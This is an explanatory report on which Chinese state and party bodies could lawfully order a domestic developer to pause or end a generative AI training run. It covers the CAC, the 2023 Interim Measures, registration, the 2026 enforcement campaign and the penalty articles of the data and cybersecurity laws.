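# Chinese state powers to suspend generative AI model development

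## Training runs, Chinese regulators and the kinds of order they can give

Several bodies of the Chinese state and the Chinese Communist Party hold powers that they could use to make a domestic company stop developing a generative AI model (one that produces text, images, audio or video). No single law contains all these powers. China still had no comprehensive AI statute in November 2026, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026), a news report on a planning official's promise to speed up work on one. Officials rely instead on general laws about data, network security and emergencies, and on ministry rules for particular kinds of AI service. Much of the legal uncertainty about stopping a model's training arises because those ministry rules mostly concern products that the public can use, and a model in training is not yet available to the public.

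### What a training run is

A training run is the computation that produces a model. The model starts as a very large set of numbers, called parameters, with more or less random values. Software feeds it a batch of text, compares its prediction of each next word with the actual next word, and adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. A large run repeats this with new batches many thousands of times, often over weeks or months, on thousands of chips that have to work in sync.

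Developers call this long first stage pre-training. Before it starts, they collect and clean data and try out designs on a small scale. Afterwards, in post-training, they train the model further on sample answers and on scored attempts at tasks, so that it follows instructions and refuses some requests. They then test the model and may release it, either as a service, by running it on servers and letting customers send requests to it, or by publishing its parameters for anyone to download.

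Officials can have a service switched off because a company has to keep it running. Nobody can recall published parameters once people have copied them to their own computers. A training run, like a service, needs machines and electricity the whole time, but officials may not know it is happening because it has no users or app and often no public announcement.

China's main rule on generative AI is the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services (*生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法*, 2023), in force since 15 August 2023. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC, 国家网信办), which regulates the internet, issued the Measures with the agreement of six other bodies. Under Article 2, they govern services offered to the public in mainland China. They do not apply to companies and research institutions that develop the technology without offering such a service.

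### What stopping a run involves

A halt order here means any instruction from a state or party body to stop a training run. It could require pausing the run, ending it permanently, or shutting down the machines.

Pausing is technically easy. Chips in large clusters fail often, so engineers have the software save a checkpoint at regular intervals. A checkpoint holds the parameters, the running averages that the software uses to size its next adjustments, and the place it has reached in the data. In one common set-up this comes to about 14 bytes per parameter: two for a working copy, four for a more precise copy and eight for two running averages. For a model with 500 billion parameters that makes

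500 × 10⁹ × 14 bytes = 7 × 10¹² bytes,

or 7 terabytes, which fits on one large hard drive. Engineers who receive an order to pause can save a last checkpoint, stop the job and resume from the same step months later. If someone cuts the power without warning, they lose only the work since the last save. The larger costs are rent on idle chips and time lost to competitors.

Ending a run for good is a much bigger demand, because the company has to delete its checkpoints or undertake never to use them. To verify this, an official has to establish that no copy survives elsewhere. A checkpoint from late in pre-training is already a working model, though rougher than the developer planned, and the company could take it straight into post-training. An order that bans only further pre-training may therefore leave much of the model's ability in place.

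Officials can also go to the data centre, disconnect the racks and seal the doors without the developer's cooperation. But this may stop the work of every other customer on the same machines, and it does not affect any checkpoint the developer has copied elsewhere.

### An example developer

Suppose a private developer in Hangzhou, the eastern city where Alibaba and DeepSeek are based, is two months into training a model that nobody outside the company has used. It rents a cluster of chips from a data-centre operator well over a thousand kilometres away in Inner Mongolia, a northern region with a cool climate and cheap electricity.

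This arrangement, which is not unusual, gives the authorities two places to apply pressure. Engineers in Hangzhou can stop the job with a command. The operator's staff in Inner Mongolia control the doors, the network and the power supply, but they may know little about what each customer is training. Regulators have local offices in both places, under different regional governments. The new model serves no users, so the developer has had no service based on it to register with the CAC.

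### The ranking of Chinese norms

The demands an official can lawfully make of a company depend on the legal text behind them. The *Legislation Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023), a National People's Congress statute on how Chinese bodies make law, ranks these texts. Statutes, which the Congress (the national legislature) or its Standing Committee passes, rank below the constitution. Administrative regulations, which the State Council (China's cabinet) adopts and the premier signs, rank next. Departmental rules, which ministries and similar agencies issue, rank below both statutes and administrative regulations.

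Departmental rules have equal authority, so the industry ministry cannot override a CAC rule with one of its own. The State Council settles conflicts between departmental rules and can change or annul any of them. When a matter falls within the authority of more than one department, the departments must issue a rule jointly or ask the State Council to issue a regulation. This helps explain why seven bodies issued the Interim Measures together.

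The rank of a legal text also limits what it can contain. A ministry cannot use a departmental rule to give itself new powers without a basis in a higher-ranking text. Requisitioning private property requires a statute, or at least a specific authorisation from the legislature to the State Council, so no ministry could give itself the right to take over the rented cluster by issuing a rule.

The legislature can fill a gap in the law quickly. The Standing Committee normally considers a bill at three meetings before a vote, but in an emergency it may vote after one. New laws generally do not apply retroactively. The Hangzhou developer could cite that principle against punishment for its first two months of training, but probably not against a ban on training in the third month.

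China's AI-specific regulation consists mostly of departmental rules. The closest thing to an AI provision in a statute is Article 20 of the Cybersecurity Law, which the legislature added in 2025. According to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*, Article 20 commits the state to support AI innovation and to strengthen ethical governance, risk prevention and security supervision, but does not set detailed duties for companies.

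Cities and provinces can add local regulations if these do not contradict statutes or State Council regulations. *AI立法地方探路* (2026), in the state-run weekly Outlook (瞭望), describes a draft regulation that Hangzhou released for public comment that summer. It would make providers of generative AI services responsible for preventing illegal output and handling incidents, and would require algorithm providers to assess their algorithms for fairness and explainability. Like the other local drafts from the same period, it is titled as a measure to promote the AI industry.

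Technical standards are not in this ranking because they give no official the authority to stop a training run. A standard can describe how a developer should screen training data. Most Chinese AI standards are recommendations, and they gain force when a regulator uses one as the checklist for an assessment.

Party documents also stand outside the ranking, but they carry much more weight in practice because Article 3 of the Legislation Law places lawmaking under the party's leadership. Party regulations traditionally bound only party members. *Behind the Facade of China's Cyber Super-Regulator*, a 2022 analysis from DigiChina, a Stanford project on Chinese digital policy, reported that the party was increasingly using these regulations in areas it had once left to the state, sometimes jointly with state bodies. A private company might reasonably doubt that such a document legally binds it,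 but the officials who license and inspect the company are unlikely to exempt it on that ground.

### The bodies that matter

NPC Observer's *State Council Organizational Chart* (2023) lists more than two dozen ministries and commissions under the State Council. Only a few have obvious authority over a company that trains AI models.

| Body | Relevant field of control |
|---|---|
| State Council | Regulations, direction of the ministries, disputes between them |
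| CAC | Online content, data security, personal information, registration of AI services |
| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) | Telecoms and data-centre licences, the electronics and software industries |
| Ministry of Public Security (MPS) | Police work, cybercrime, security inspections of computer systems |
| National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) | Economic planning, large investment projects, energy, data infrastructure |
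| Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) | Research policy, state research programmes, research ethics |
| Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) | Foreign trade, export controls, foreign investment |

The NDRC oversees the National Energy Administration and the National Data Administration. The latter took over data and digital development duties under the plan in DigiChina's *Translation* (2023). Influence over both electricity and computing infrastructure gives the NDRC some leverage over the Inner Mongolia cluster, even if it takes no position on the model.

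The same reorganisation moved planning for high-tech industry from MOST to MIIT, while MOST kept basic research and the national laboratories. In a speech to the legislature, State Councillor Xiao Jie (肖捷) presented the ministry's restructuring as a way to strengthen central party leadership over science (肖, 2023, *关于国务院机构改革方案的说明*).

The lead on AI has moved between these agencies as priorities changed. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) traces it from MOST, which coordinated a state push for rapid growth from 2017, to the CAC during the crackdown on technology companies that began in 2020. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022 and the economy weakened, the leadership gave the NDRC a larger role alongside the CAC. The CAC's first draft of the Interim Measures, in April 2023, would have required developers to guarantee that all training data and output were true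 and accurate. Scholars objected publicly, Baidu lobbied quietly, and the final text was softer. So the CAC does not always get the AI rules it proposes, at least when growth is more urgent.

The party's central commissions rank above the ministries, and top leaders use them to set policy across several agencies. The Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, led by Xi Jinping, covers the internet and data. The Central National Security Commission has no state counterpart. The Central Science and Technology Commission dates from the 2023 reorganisation, and MOST serves as its office.

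### The CAC's double identity

The CAC is both a state regulator and the staff office of a party commission. It began in 2011 within the party-state propaganda system, as an office for policing online content. In 2014 it merged with the office of a new party leading group on cybersecurity, and in 2018 the party raised that group to a commission. DigiChina's *China's Cyberspace Authorities Set to Gain Clout in Reorganization* interpreted the upgrade as consolidating party supervision of cyberspace despite power struggles among lower-level bodies.

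The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) has two names under an arrangement officially called "one institution, two nameplates". It fines companies and issues rules as the CAC. Inside the party, it is the Office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, which Lingua Sinica's *Cyberspace Administration of China* describes as the commission's executive arm. Zhuang Rongwen, who became the CAC's director in 2018, also served as deputy head of the party's propaganda department.

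Under this arrangement, a company that receives an order may find it hard to tell whether the CAC is applying a statute or passing on a party decision, and may also find it hard to sue. DigiChina found no lawsuit against the central CAC. In 2019 a Harbin court held that the city's equivalent office was not an administrative body that could be sued, but Shanghai's office was a defendant in 2020 and apparently did not contest its status.

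DigiChina also asked in 2022 whether the CAC's rules counted as departmental rules, since the State Council did not list the CAC as one of its agencies. The 2023 amendment to the Legislation Law seems to have settled most of this, because Article 91 now allows "bodies prescribed by law" to issue departmental rules. It remains unclear who can make the CAC follow those rules.

### Five kinds of order

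Chinese administrative law classifies official acts by their purpose, and the classification determines what an agency must show and which procedure it must follow.

A correction order requires a company to fix a breach of the law, but it is not in itself a punishment. If the CAC found that the Hangzhou developer had gathered personal information unlawfully for its training data, it could order the company to remove that information. Whether the training run had to stop in the meantime would depend on the order's wording and on whether engineers could remove the data without starting again.

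An administrative penalty punishes a breach, and an agency can impose one without going to court. Penalties include warnings, fines, loss of a licence and suspension of business. A fine would not stop a training run, but a suspension of business could if it covered research as well as sales.

Coercive measures come earlier and are temporary. Officials seal premises or seize equipment to preserve evidence or contain a danger while they work out what happened. If police sealed the server hall in Inner Mongolia, the run would stop that day, before anyone had decided whether the developer had broken a rule.

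When a disaster or a serious threat to public safety occurs or is imminent, governments can use emergency measures to close sites and restrict activities, even if the companies affected have done nothing wrong. Halting a training run this way would be difficult, because the government would have to show that a computation in a data centre amounts to such an event.

The last kind, the informal instruction, has no fixed legal form. Officials may summon executives to a meeting and tell them what to correct (a *yuetan*, which some laws mention), or they may make unpublished requests by telephone, a practice known as window guidance. The company usually has no document to challenge, and its other business with the same officials is generally reason enough to comply.

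In practice these categories overlap. DiDi, a ride-hailing company, sold shares in New York in mid-2021, after the CAC had reportedly asked it informally to wait. Two days after the sale, the CAC opened a cybersecurity review and barred DiDi from registering new users, and soon afterwards it ordered app stores to remove the company's apps. A year later it fined DiDi 1.2 billion US dollars. DigiChina thought it unclear whether the CAC had legal authority for the review, the registration ban or the removal of the apps, and noted that the agency proposed a rule requiring advance review of such share sales only after the review had begun. This uncertainty did not delay the first order. But officials could put pressure on DiDi by removing its app from stores and cutting off new customers. The Hangzhou developer has neither an app nor a flow of new customers, so officials would have to reach its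 engineers or the operator of its machines.

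## Filing, registration and suspension under the rules for AI services

The CAC's power over companies that offer AI to the Chinese public resembles its power over DiDi, which it exercised through access to app stores and new customers. An AI company has to put its service on record, and the CAC can reject the application, ask for changes first, or act against a service that has no record. The two main kinds of record are algorithm filing and generative AI registration. Chinese officials call both *beian* (备案), so English accounts often confuse them.

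### Algorithm filing

Algorithm filing started with the Provisions on the Management of Algorithmic Recommendations in Internet Information Services, in force since 1 March 2022. These departmental rules cover services that use algorithms to choose, rank or generate what users see, such as news feeds, search engines and online shops. A provider must file if its service has "public opinion properties" or the "capacity for social mobilization", which the rules do not define. *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance Through Comparative Analysis* (Pi, Li and Singh, 2026), which compares China's register with a British one, found that in practice the test covers all AI services open to the Chinese public, including chatbots, image generators and interfaces that let users' own software send requests to a model.

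A second set of rules, on "deep synthesis" (software-generated text, speech, images and video), has extended the filing duty since 10 January 2023. According to *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (2026), an overview of AI regulation by the Chinese law firm Han Kun, the duty applies to service providers and also to technical supporters, which supply the generating technology for someone else's product. A developer that never deals with the public may therefore have to file, but only once another company's service uses its model.

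Article 24 of the 2022 provisions requires a provider to file within ten working days after starting the service, but companies have good reason to file earlier because some app stores will not list a new app without a filing number. Pi and colleagues treat the whole system as a form of approval before launch. A provider must report changes to its entry within ten working days and cancel the entry within twenty working days of closing the service.

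The company sends the CAC its business licence, the identity papers of its legal representative and of the employee responsible for the algorithm, and an assessment of the algorithm's risks on an official template. It also describes its data sources, the model's design, the product and the number of monthly users. The CAC publishes only the names of the company, algorithm and product, the algorithm's type and purpose, and the filing number. It releases these in batches as Word documents, with no search page.

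A company that does not file may be unable to launch its service, or may have to take it down and pay a fine. In extreme cases, the individuals responsible face criminal liability.

Pi and colleagues compiled the published batches and counted 5,822 entries from 3,787 organisations by November 2025. Services that generate content made up 67.3% of the entries, and technical support for generative AI made up another 20%. Most organisations (76%) had filed a single algorithm. Tencent had filed the most, 33, followed by ByteDance with 23 and Baidu with 19. DeepSeek had filed two, the first in the June 2024 batch, although it had released several large models by the time of the count.

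Officials who wanted to stop training could use the register to find out which companies have products and whom to telephone at each one. As DeepSeek's low number illustrates, the register does not list training runs, because a company files when it has a service to offer and may train several models for the same service.

### Generative AI registration

Article 17 of the Interim Measures requires providers of generative AI services that meet the same public-opinion test to undergo a security assessment as well as file their algorithms. A separate and more demanding procedure has developed around this assessment, along with a lighter one for apps that only send requests to a model the CAC has already registered. The CAC calls the lighter procedure *dengji* (登记), referred to here as "local listing".

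| Record | What it covers | Who handles it | How officials check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm filing | Public services that recommend, rank or generate content, and suppliers of the technology | CAC, through an online portal | Mostly whether the documents are in order |
| Generative AI registration | Public services based on large generative models | Local CAC office, then the national CAC | Documents, consultations and tests of the model |
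| Local listing | Apps that call a registered model | Local CAC office | Short procedure |

For registration, the company supplements its algorithm documents with a user agreement, the rules its staff follow to label training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. The local office discusses the file with the company and tests the model, often over several rounds. Pi and colleagues point out that these offline rounds have no explicit legal basis. They could not establish how thoroughly officials verify what companies submit.

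The test questions come from a technical standard. *Navigating China's regulatory approach to generative artificial intelligence and large language models* (Zou and Zhang, 2025) describes the first version, TC260-003, which a national cybersecurity committee issued in February 2024 to cover training data, models, safety measures and assessments. Under that version, a company needed a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and its model had to give acceptable answers to at least 90% of a sample of them. The company also had to check each source of training data before collecting from it, and exclude any source in which more than 5% of the material was illegal or harmful. A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, replaced that version in 2025. The T marks it as a recommendation, but Pi and colleagues describe it as the benchmark that companies have to meet in practice. It calls for audits of training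 data as well as checks on output.

A developer that hopes to register has to carry out these data checks before training starts, well before it applies, because engineers cannot easily remove a bad source from a model already trained on it.

Outsiders cannot reliably tell how long registration takes, because the Interim Measures set no deadline for a decision and the CAC publishes the period in which a service completed registration but not when the company applied. The lack of a deadline favours the regulator, because a local office can delay a model by asking for another round of tests without formally refusing registration.

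Most of the growth is recent. *China TMT*, a newsletter from the law firm Bird & Bird, gives 611 registered services and 306 local listings on 1 November 2025. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) gives 748 and 435 at the end of that year. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026) gives 1,245 and 955 by 31 October 2026. New registrations rose from about 37 a month in 2025 to about 50 a month in the first ten months of 2026.

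The same announcement records only one change to an existing registration in September and October 2026. Chinese companies replace the models behind their services much more often than that. Either they do not report most replacements, or the CAC does not consider them changes worth publishing. Either way, a company with a registered chatbot can probably train and introduce a successor with less scrutiny than it faced the first time.

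### Training in the text of the Interim Measures

Several articles of the Interim Measures deal with training despite the exemption in Article 2, and a regulator who wanted to stop a training run would start with those.

The most important provision is Article 7 of the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), translated in AGORA, a database of AI laws. The article requires providers to carry out pre-training and later "optimization training" lawfully. They must use data and base models from lawful sources, respect intellectual property, and use personal information only with consent or on another legal ground. They must also take effective steps to make the training data more accurate and diverse. Article 8 adds rules for labelling data by hand during research and development, and Article 4 requires measures against discrimination when companies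 select training data and build models.

When regulators inspect a generative AI service, Article 19 requires the provider to explain its training data and algorithms and give technical help. The AGORA text lists "sources, models, types" among the things to explain. Digital Policy Alert's *China*, another unofficial translation, has "source, scale, type", which is closer to the Chinese. The difference matters a little because an inspector who can ask about the scale of the data can roughly estimate how large a training run was.

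Under Article 21, regulators first punish breaches with the penalties in the cybersecurity, data security and personal information laws and other statutes. Where those laws set no penalty for the breach, regulators can issue a warning, criticise the company publicly or order a correction by a deadline. If the company refuses, or the case is serious, they can order it to suspend "the related services". The article does not mention suspending research, training or the use of computers. Whether a departmental rule can lawfully create a suspension penalty is a separate question.

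Article 14 of the Measures requires a provider that discovers illegal output to stop generating it, correct the model, for example by training it further, and report to the authorities. A complete ban on training would interfere with this duty, so an order to stop training at a company with a live service would need an exception for such corrections.

### What the April 2023 draft would have allowed

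The CAC's first draft, published on 11 April 2023, was stricter than the final text in several ways. Critics attacked its requirement to guarantee true and accurate data. Zou and Zhang also read the draft as covering more than services for the public, and it would have required providers to retrain a model within three months of discovering unlawful content. The final text narrowed the scope and dropped the three-month deadline.

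The Library of Congress' *China*, a legal note from July 2023, lists other changes from the draft rules. The draft required every provider to apply for a security assessment before offering a generative AI service to the public, while the final Article 17 requires one only from providers that meet the public-opinion test. The final rules also dropped a duty to collect users' real identities, a fine of up to 100,000 yuan (then about 13,900 US dollars), and a sentence making providers responsible for the legality of their training data's sources, though Article 7 still requires those sources to be lawful.

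The narrower scope is the most important change for a halt order. Under a rule that also governed private development, the CAC could have argued that training a model on unlawful data was itself a breach, even if the company had no users. The seven issuing bodies chose a text that makes this argument much harder. They also moved towards promoting the industry. Article 3 provides for "tolerant and cautious" supervision, and Articles 5 and 6 encourage new applications, home-grown algorithms and chips, and shared computing resources. Using the Interim Measures to stop development in general would go against their stated purpose.

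### Two readings of the exemption

If the Hangzhou developer has never offered anything to the public, it is not a provider under Article 22, which defines a provider as an organisation that uses generative AI technology to provide generative AI services. Article 7 therefore does not bind it, Article 19 gives no right to inspect it, and there is no service to suspend under Article 21. A lawyer for the company would have a strong case that the rules apply only to services, since that reading fits all of these articles.

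A developer that already runs a chatbot on an older model is a provider, and Article 7 refers to providers' pre-training without limiting this to the model now in use. It is unclear whether the exemption in Article 2 still covers the training of a new model, because the Chinese sentence can be read in two ways and the two English translations differ. In the AGORA version, the Measures do not apply where enterprises develop the technology "but have not provided" services to the public. A company with a chatbot has provided one, so it might fall outside the exemption altogether. In the Digital Policy Alert version, the exemption covers research, development and applications "that are not provided to the public", which would include the unreleased model regardless of what else the company sells.

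On the broader reading, the CAC could ask the developer where the data for the new run came from and order it to correct any breach, which might interrupt the run. But if the company refused, the penalty in the Measures themselves would apply to its chatbot, and it would have to weigh the new model against the income from the old one. To penalise the data handling directly, the CAC would have to use one of the statutes that Article 21 refers to.

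The broader reading matters in practice because nearly all of China's best-known model developers run public services, including Alibaba (Qwen), ByteDance (Doubao), Tencent (Yuanbao) and Baidu (Ernie Bot). The exemption most clearly protects start-ups without a product, university laboratories and companies that build models for their own use.

A company with no service may be protected only until it launches one. It then becomes a provider, and the duties in Article 7 apply to it. An official reviewing its application can ask about data it collected a year earlier. The company knows this from the start and is likely to choose its data accordingly. Regulators thus have some influence over training runs they have no clear authority to stop, but they use it after the run, when the money for computing has been spent.

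### What a refusal does to the incentive to train

If the CAC refuses to register a model, its developer loses the domestic public market. It also loses many smaller customers, because an app can use the short local procedure only if the model it calls is already registered. The 955 apps with a local listing in October 2026 all depended on a registered model.

The developer can still use the model internally, for example to write training data for another model, and can offer it abroad if there is demand and export rules allow it. It can also supply the model to Chinese companies for purely internal work, a use that Article 2 excludes from the Measures. It might publish the parameters, although regulators could argue that open publication amounts to a service to the public. These options would be worth almost nothing to a maker of companion apps, but a developer with large industrial customers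 might lose little.

Timing matters too, as a calculation with invented figures shows. Suppose a three-month run costs 90 million yuan, spread evenly. A registered model would earn 200 million yuan from the Chinese public, and the other uses would bring in 20 million in any case. If *p* is the chance of registration, the developer should start only if

200*p* + 20 > 90, so that *p* > 0.35.

After two months it has spent 60 million yuan, which it cannot get back. It now has to compare the expected income only with the 30 million still to pay:

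200*p* + 20 > 30, so that *p* > 0.05.

If the CAC warned developers that it would probably refuse registration, many would therefore decide not to start a training run, but few would abandon one that was two-thirds complete. To make the Hangzhou developer give up in its third month, officials would have to convince it that refusal was almost certain, or also threaten its other income.

For now, some local governments encourage registration and have a reason to help companies through the procedure. Pi and colleagues report that several pay subsidies for successful registrations, and that Shenzhen offers up to one million yuan per algorithm.

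### The 2026 enforcement campaign

On 30 April 2026 the CAC began a four-month national campaign against what it called disorder in AI applications. Chinese internet regulators regularly run such campaigns. The CAC's central office picks the problems, local offices and companies look for cases, and the CAC publishes totals at the end of each phase. The state news agency Xinhua reported in *China launches campaign to rectify improper AI content production* (2026) that officials would check whether large models had met their registration duties. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration announced investigation into AI application over data security* (2026) listed large-model providers among the targets.

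The first phase was the most closely related to model training. According to MLex's *China launches four-month crackdown targeting 'disorder' in AI applications* (2026), it covered unregistered models, weak safety review, unsafe handling of training data and data poisoning (planting false or harmful material for a model to learn from). Xinhua reported the CAC's results on 6 July, 67 days after the launch. Officials had dealt with more than 14,000 AI products, including websites, apps and agents (programs that carry out tasks or play a character for the user). They had also removed more than six million pieces of content, acted against 26,000 accounts and taken down nine open-source datasets.

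Most of the 14,000 products were probably small. Ma and Zhang (2026) reported in *Chinese LLMs Doubao, Qwen to shut down personalized AI agents*, an article in the state-run Global Times, that Shanghai's internet office alone had announced the removal of more than 14,000 agents by 26 June. If the two offices counted the same way, Shanghai's agents make up nearly the whole national figure. Users can set up such an agent on a company's platform in minutes, and deleting one does not affect the model behind it.

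The nine datasets are more relevant to a halt. Taking down a dataset prevents new downloads, so a developer about to start a training run might have to find a replacement. A developer that had already copied the data could carry on. The published results do not mention any order to delete copies or retrain models.

The campaign also appears to have changed how companies prepare for training. In Zhejiang, the province that includes Hangzhou, the CAC's office examined models' filtering and the safety of their training data, then had companies make corrections and repeat their tests. DeepSeek added software to its data collection and preparation to detect tampered samples. These changes improved a development process that officials expected to continue.

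The second phase dealt mainly with content. By 2 September officials had removed 5.61 million pieces of unlawful material and acted against 49,000 accounts and 2,400 websites and apps, according to Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026). Xinhua also reported that Doubao, Yuanbao, Qwen and Ernie Bot had tightened their review of training material as well as output. In a statement that Xinhua published in Chinese the same day, the CAC threatened services that refused to make corrections with warnings, fines, removal from app stores or closure.

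Neither set of results includes a halted training run. This is only weak evidence that none took place, because the CAC publishes these figures to warn users and companies about visible offences and might not disclose an order concerning an unreleased model. The results do show that its local offices have experience in finding an app, contacting the platform and having the app removed within weeks.

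The campaign did not slow registration either. The CAC registered 120 services in May and June, according to Yicai's *国家网信办：截至6月30日累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026), and 124 in July and August, according to Yicai's *国家网信办：7月至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026). Some of the companies that registered services may have applied because the campaign had made operating without registration riskier.

### The rules on humanlike AI

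While the campaign was running, the CAC was preparing to enforce a new departmental rule, the Interim Measures for the Management of AI Human-Like Interaction Services. Five bodies published it on 10 April 2026, and it came into force on 15 July. It covers services that imitate a human personality and offer continuing emotional contact, such as virtual partners. *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), a guide by the law firm Latham & Watkins, notes that the rule excludes customer service, work assistants, education and scientific research.

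Providers must assess the safety of such a service before launch and send a report to the provincial CAC office. They must do so again when they reach one million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users, and app stores must check compliance. Article 11 sets duties for pre-training and later training similar to those in the 2023 Measures, and adds duties on synthetic data and regular inspection of datasets. Providers also need separate consent before they train models on sensitive personal information from users' conversations, which could deprive a companion-app company of some of its most useful data.

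The penalties go further than they did in 2023. If no statute sets a penalty, regulators can stop a service from accepting new users while the provider makes corrections. If the provider refuses or the case is serious, they can order it to end the service and fine it between 10,000 and 100,000 yuan. The maximum fine rises to 200,000 yuan, about 30,000 US dollars, if the violation harms someone's life or health. These fines are small compared with the cost of training a large model, so the order to end the service is the more serious penalty.

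Latham & Watkins thinks internal use and R&D probably fall outside these rules as well, because they do not involve an offer to the public. The CAC and its partner ministries had almost three years of experience with the 2023 Measures when they wrote the new ones, and they kept the same limit. This makes it less likely that the 2023 exemption was an oversight.

In early July, before the rules took effect, ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen announced that they would shut down their personalised agents on 15 July, Ma and Zhang reported. Doubao gave users until 15 October to export their conversations before it deleted the data. It described the closure as a product adjustment, and one commentator in the article thought that the companies also wanted to spend less on features with little commercial promise. The rules may not have been the only cause, but the date is hard to explain without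 them. Only one of the 133 services that the Cyberspace Administration of China registered in September and October offered humanlike interaction.

The companies closed these features 96 days after the rules appeared, and there is no report that either received an individual order. They lost little, because each gave up one feature of a much larger product and could keep the underlying model. A company told to abandon a training run would lose the model itself, so it would have far more reason to argue or delay.

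The dates also give a rough idea of how long the CAC would need to extend its rules to training. In 2023, the Interim Measures went from published draft to final text in 93 days and came into force 33 days later. The CAC released the draft of the humanlike rules on 27 December 2025, published the final version 104 days later and allowed companies another 96 days to prepare. At that pace, a new rule on training would take four to seven months from first draft to legal effect, and the Hangzhou developer, already two months into its run, could well have finished by then.

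## Suspension orders under the cybersecurity, data security and personal information laws

Regulators would use the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law to penalise the handling of training data itself, and not only the chatbot built on it. These are the statutes behind Article 21 of the Interim Measures, and they outrank the Measures. They cover anyone who runs a network or handles data in mainland China, whether or not they serve the public.

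China's cybersecurity, data security and personal information laws all allow officials to suspend business in some cases, using two kinds of order. An order to "suspend relevant business" (暂停相关业务) stops the activity connected with the breach. An order to "suspend operations for rectification" (停业整顿) closes the company's business until it has fixed the problem. The laws define neither phrase, so officials have some room to decide what counts as relevant.

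### The amended Cybersecurity Law

The legislature amended the Cybersecurity Law in October 2025, with effect from 1 January 2026. According to the Library of Congress, this was the first change since the law came into force in 2017. The amendment added Article 20, which covers AI. CSET's *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026), a full translation from a research centre at Georgetown University, shows that none of the penalty articles refers to Article 20, so officials cannot punish a developer for breaching it.

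The law's older duties apply to a training cluster. Article 76 defines a network as a system of computers and related equipment that collects, stores, transmits, exchanges and processes information. Network operators are those who own or manage networks or provide network services. The data-centre company in Inner Mongolia is clearly an operator, and the Hangzhou developer probably is too, since it manages the machines it rents. Operators must protect their systems against intrusion and data theft, keep network logs for at least six months and prepare for security incidents.

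The CAC, the telecoms regulators and the police all enforce these duties, each in its own field. Under Article 61, they first order the operator to correct the problem and give it a warning, and may add a fine of 10,000 to 50,000 yuan. If the operator refuses or its failure causes harm, the fine rises to between 50,000 and 500,000 yuan. The fine can reach 2 million yuan for a large data leak and 10 million yuan, or about 1.5 million US dollars, for the gravest consequences. Article 61 does not allow officials to suspend the operator's business at any of these levels.

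These fines used to be lower. The Beijing police's *北京市公安局网络安全管理行政处罚裁量基准*, a guide to penalties that follows the law's old numbering, sets fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan for an operator that refuses to make corrections. It also puts failures of basic network security in the least serious of three categories. An officer following it would have had little reason to treat a poorly protected cluster as an emergency.

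Suspension appears in four other articles:

- Article 63 covers the sale of key network equipment that has not passed security certification or testing.
- Article 64 covers companies that let users sign up for certain services without proving their identity.
- Article 65 covers improper security testing and improper publication of security flaws.
- Article 69 covers operators that fail to stop the transmission of banned information.

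Article 69 is the most relevant to an AI company, because officials could try to use it against a chatbot or a platform that spreads illegal content. It would be hard to apply to training, because the duties it enforces concern information that users publish or that regulators have told the operator to stop transmitting, and a training dataset is stored privately.

Article 29 is the closest thing in this law to a rule on dangerous capabilities. It bans hacking, data theft, and supplying programs "specifically used" for such activities. Police can fine a company up to a million yuan for a breach and detain individuals for up to 15 days. General-purpose AI models are not specifically for hacking, though some are good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and an official might argue that these are hacking tools. Even then, a developer that has released nothing has not supplied the model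 to anyone. The article would be more useful against a developer that had broken into other companies' systems to collect training data.

### The Data Security Law

The Data Security Law has been in force since 1 September 2021. Article 3 defines data as any record of information, in electronic or other form. It defines *chuli* (处理) to include collecting, storing, using, processing, transmitting, providing and disclosing data. DigiChina translates *chuli* as "handling", while China Daily's *Data Security Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021) translates it as "processing". Pre-training involves most of the listed activities.

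Under Article 45, a company can be penalised for breaching any of three duties. It must run a data security management system with suitable technical protection (Article 27). It must watch for risks, fix weaknesses at once and report incidents (Article 29). If it handles "important data", it must also assess the risks regularly and send the results to regulators (Article 30). Regional and sectoral authorities draw up catalogues of important data, based on the harm that a leak or misuse could cause. Sinocism's *Measures for Network Data Security Risk Assessment* (2026) contains separate rules on risk assessment, which the CAC adopted on 1 June 2026 with the consent of MIIT and the MPS.

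For an ordinary breach, officials order corrections, issue a warning and may fine the company between 50,000 and 500,000 yuan. They can suspend its business only if it refuses to make corrections or has caused serious consequences, such as a large leak. The fine is then between 500,000 and 2 million yuan, and they can also revoke its licences.

A stricter rule protects "core data", which concerns national security, the lifelines of the economy, important aspects of people's livelihoods or major public interests. A company that breaks the rules for such data and thereby endangers national sovereignty, security or development interests faces a fine of 2 million to 10 million yuan. Officials can also suspend its business, even if it has not refused to correct the violation.

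Article 46 covers illegal transfers of important data abroad. The Chinese text limits suspension to serious cases, which carry a fine of 1 million to 10 million yuan. DigiChina's translation omits this distinction, so suspension appears to be available for any breach. A developer that rented extra computing power abroad and copied important data there could fall under this article.

Sector regulators, including those for industry and telecoms, enforce the law in their own fields. The police and state security agencies also have enforcement duties, and the CAC coordinates work on network data. A developer could receive an order from any of these agencies, and would probably have to deal with whichever started looking into it first.

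### The Personal Information Protection Law

The Personal Information Protection Law has the largest fines of the three statutes and the most direct power over equipment. NPC Observer lists the 2021 text as current. The law defines handling in nearly the same way as the Data Security Law, but it covers only information about identified or identifiable people.

Almost any large collection of web text contains personal information. Under Article 13 of the Personal Information Protection Law, a company needs consent or another legal ground to use it. One ground covers information that people have published themselves or that is already lawfully public, provided the company uses it within a "reasonable scope". Under Article 27, people can refuse this use, and the company needs their consent if the use would greatly affect their rights. A developer can argue that learning general patterns from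 public web pages is reasonable, but that argument is weaker for leaked customer records or private messages.

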